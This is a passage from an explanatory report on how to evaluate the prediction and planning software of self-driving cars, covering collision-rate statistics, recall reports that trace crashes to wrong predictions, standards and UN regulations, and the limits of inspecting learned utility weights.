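| **Driving on roads** | This software's crash rate was below a stated limit on these roads in this period | The crash records are complete, and the software did not change in ways that matter | The predictor is accurate, or the car will be as safe in another city |

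A safety case usually needs several of these results, because one result can support an assumption that another depends on. For example, a decision test relies on the assumption that people respond to a merge as the simulated drivers do. A randomised experiment with human participants can check this, but adding more open-loop scenes cannot.

The length of a test also limits the safety claim it can support. Ma and colleagues give the example of a mildly assertive merge that avoids a collision but sets off a chain of braking behind it. This merge would count as a success in a simulation that ends after a few seconds or scores only the ego vehicle.

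Failures are easier to interpret than successes. One collision in a realistic scene disproves the claim that the car can always handle that scene, but a car that completes a run without collisions may still have a substantial collision rate.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a car collides with probability p in each scene, independently of the others. The chance of no collision in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on the collision rate at 95 per cent confidence:

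p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 clean scenes, the limit is 5.8 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of 50 would happen less than one time in twenty. For a large number of clean scenes, n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A limit of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean scenes, and a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

Each observed collision raises the upper limit on the true rate. When the rate is low, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one collision and 6.3 after two. In Bouzidi and colleagues' driving tests, the best result with learned predictions was one collision in 50 scenes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.1 per cent.

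These limits assume that the scenes are independent. If 50 scenes come from ten drives, five from each, and outcomes within a drive have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 17 independent scenes. The upper limit on the collision rate after a run with no collisions is then about 16 per cent. The limits also don't hold if engineers fix the software after each collision and rerun the same scenes until all 50 are clean, because they have then tuned the software to those scenes.

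Converting a limit on collisions per scene into a limit per mile requires knowing how often such scenes occur, whether the tested ones are typical, and how the car performs the rest of the time. Evaluators pick contested merges because they are difficult, so the collision rate in those scenes may be far higher than in ordinary traffic. Suppose the car meets one contested merge every 20 miles, and the aim is to show that these merges cause less than one collision per 500,000 miles. The collision rate must then be below one in 25,000 merges, and showing this takes about 75,000 independent scenes without a collision.

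Evaluators can oversample difficult scenes and still estimate an overall rate if they know each scene's chance of selection. If they include every contested merge in a large log but only one in a hundred ordinary stretches of road, they have to count each ordinary stretch they include a hundred times. Scenes that researchers built by hand, like those in interPlan, have no known chance of selection, so they are useful for finding faults but not for estimating a rate per mile.

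### Miles on public roads

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same rule to road deaths in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in the data they used. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher death rate would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

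If the death rate were close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the same data, so driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Published road data now cover well over that distance. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports more than 10 million fully autonomous miles, with lower rates of police-reported and injury-causing crashes than human drivers had in the same cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and estimated 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

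Waymo's crash data from 56.7 million miles are strong evidence about injuries on the roads where it operated. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the national rate in the RAND report, human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. The data also reflect the performance of the whole car, so a cautious planner could be compensating for a mediocre predictor.

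Miles driven with an older software release support a safety claim about a new one only if the developer can argue that the changes do not affect safety, because those miles provide no evidence about faults that the update introduced.

Near misses accumulate faster than crashes. European Commission researchers tested several warning measures on SHRP2, a collection of recordings of everyday human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832. An area of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Such measures can give early warning of a problem, but these results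 don't show that a fleet with half as many near misses will have half as many crashes.

### Crashes that companies traced to a wrong prediction

Companies' recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describe several crashes in which a self-driving car mispredicted what another vehicle would do.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software estimated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to The Robot Report. Cruise updated the software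 two days later, and its recall covered 300 systems.

An average open-loop score could easily have missed such a rare fault. Benchmark tracks corrected using later observations might also have hidden it by filling in the position of the front section. A test using the car's own perception output, with separate results for articulated vehicles, would have been more likely to reveal it.

Closed-loop log replay would probably have exposed the late braking if the logs included a similar scene, because the bus did not need to react to the car behind it. Cruise traced the fault to a 12 January 2023 release, so running that version and the previous one on the same bus scenes could have revealed the change before release.

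On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup partly occupied the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo concluded that its software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions. The recall covered 444 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022.

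Open-loop tests on held-out logs could not have revealed the fault unless the logs contained a vehicle towed in this way. Checking calibration on those logs would not have helped either because, as Ma and colleagues point out, better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent. If someone had thought of the situation, a simple artificial scene with a vehicle travelling in a different direction from the one it faces could have exposed the wrong forecast, even in open loop. Evaluators should also be careful about treating failures as independent, since the same fault led to both contacts with the truck.

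Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) followed a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. The fault arose when a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. When the robotaxi was travelling above 40 miles per hour, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan its path accordingly. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi in the crash slowed and steered right, but the other car had stopped to yield.

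A best-of-six score could have been excellent here if one of the six modes had the car stopping. A calibration curve for vehicles emerging from driveways, split by ego speed range, would test the model's confidence directly. A closed-loop simulation would also show whether the planner could still avoid a collision if the prediction was wrong. The simulated driver would have to be able to stop for the robotaxi, so log replay might not be enough. Two days after the crash, Zoox used simulation and analysis to confirm that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour, so the company could evidently study the fault in simulation once it knew which situation to examine.

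A wrong prediction does not always mean a bad decision. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when a vehicle approached in a lane for buses and right turns, going about 40 miles per hour where the limit was 25. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) states that the Cruise car predicted that the vehicle would turn right into its path and braked hard. The vehicle went straight and hit the rear of the Cruise car.

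Cruise argued that braking had the least potential for a serious collision, given what the car could know at the time. An open-loop test can't check this argument, because it would record only that the prediction was wrong. An evaluator could instead simulate both futures many times and compare the average harm from braking with that from driving on. Braking could be the better choice even if a right turn were less likely, provided a frontal collision would be much worse.

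Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. If the turns were independent and the software's behaviour did not change, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 4.7 / 123,560, or one in 26,000 turns.

Some faults that look like prediction errors may lie elsewhere. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride, citing 21 incidents. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) acknowledges that its cars could merge or change lanes without properly yielding to a vehicle alongside. The company did not mention a prediction error. Its updates restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Testing the predictor alone could miss such a fault, but closed-loop tests in which the car merges with another vehicle alongside would check for it directly.

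Companies wrote these reports about their own crashes, and only after deciding on a recall, so the reports cannot show how often prediction errors cause crashes. A company's statement that an update solved the problem also needs evidence. In November, Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator was questioning whether a 2025 software recall had worked.

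### Standards and regulation at the end of 2026

The main standards do not set a maximum displacement error for predictors. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case. It treats prediction as a function separate from perception and planning, and leaves the developer to define acceptable performance and justify the choice.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. These can include a wrong forecast by software that is working as designed. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. For Waymo, the angled pickup appears to have moved from the unknown group to the known one on the day of the two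 contacts. The newer ISO/TS 5083 offers guidance on demonstrating the safety of automated driving. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* describes its scope as everything from design through testing to activities after deployment.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include performance requirements and tests. They also require the manufacturer to provide documentation demonstrating that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime.

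In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are two texts under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and it was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must still start its own process to bring such a text into national law.

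GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed global technical regulation, which requires a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. Predicting other road users' behaviour is part of that task, so the manufacturer has to account for it. The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after deployment. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, both UN texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers can therefore use decision tests, but the authorities must judge whether the argument behind a test is sound.

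Manufacturers also have to justify their simulations. An existing United Nations regulation on driver assistance systems, which a human driver must supervise, has an annex on assessing the credibility of simulation tools. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 proposal for the new global regulation would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For a merging test, one limitation might be that the simulated drivers follow a fixed formula that doesn't model the choice of whether to let someone in.

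Much of the detail is still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date the UN working party could adopt its guidance on interpreting the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a meeting on 7–11 December includes end-to-end systems and how to assess whether a system drives like a competent and careful human. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until at least July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods.

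### Whether readable utilities add assurance

GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has asked the UN group to consider end-to-end systems partly because their decisions are hard to inspect, which makes the root cause of an accident difficult to find. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox could each identify a wrong prediction, presumably because their software produced predictions that engineers could examine. With a utility-based model, an engineer can also read the weights behind each prediction.

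Inspecting the utility is most useful when it is the ego vehicle's own objective. Suppose the utility subtracts 100 for a collision and 0.1 for each second of delay. The car will then accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision to save one second. An engineer can reject this trade-off without running a test. The planner uses these weights, so it doesn't matter whether others would explain human driving equally well. The actual risk still depends on the predictor. If it underestimates the chance of a collision, the car will take more risk than its weights suggest.

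Inspecting a model of other drivers can reveal what it leaves out. The penalties in Geiger and Straehle's merging model contain no term for indicator lights or for a lorry close behind, and an engineer can turn these omissions into test scenes. Inspection can also reveal a more basic assumption. A model that explains all movement by utilities would attribute preferences even to the towed pickup, which had no driver choosing its path, and an engineer could anticipate this problem from the model's definition.

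Engineers can also limit what a model predicts by constraining its readable parameters. In the earlier speed example, if they require w to be at least 0.5, every utility that fits the logs predicts a speed of at least 7 metres per second at pressure k = 4. The planner will then never rely on the driver slowing to the 6 metres per second needed for the merge. This guarantee covers only the model's predictions, and a real driver may still behave differently.

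Inspecting the weights gives false assurance when they are not identifiable. In the speed example, w = 1 and w = 0.25 both look plausible but lead to opposite merging decisions. A reviewer who sees only the weight that training produced has no reason to object to it, and asking for a more plausible one would not help.

Some weights can also suggest preferences that drivers don't have. In the potential-shaping example, a reviewer might conclude that drivers enjoy merging and dislike the highway, although the added bonus and penalties don't affect behaviour.

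If a neural network sets new weights for each scene, as it does for most of the parameters in Geiger and Straehle's model, an engineer can read the weights for every recorded merge and still not know what the network will output for a new one. Limiting the outputs helps, as does checking the weights while the car drives and switching to a more cautious plan when they fall outside the range seen in testing.

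A safety case that relies on learned utilities should report the full range of weights that fit the data and what the planner would do under each. It can use the prediction if all of these weights lead to the same one. If they lead to different predictions about whether the driver in the lane will make room, the safety case needs either new evidence about how people respond or a planner that waits.
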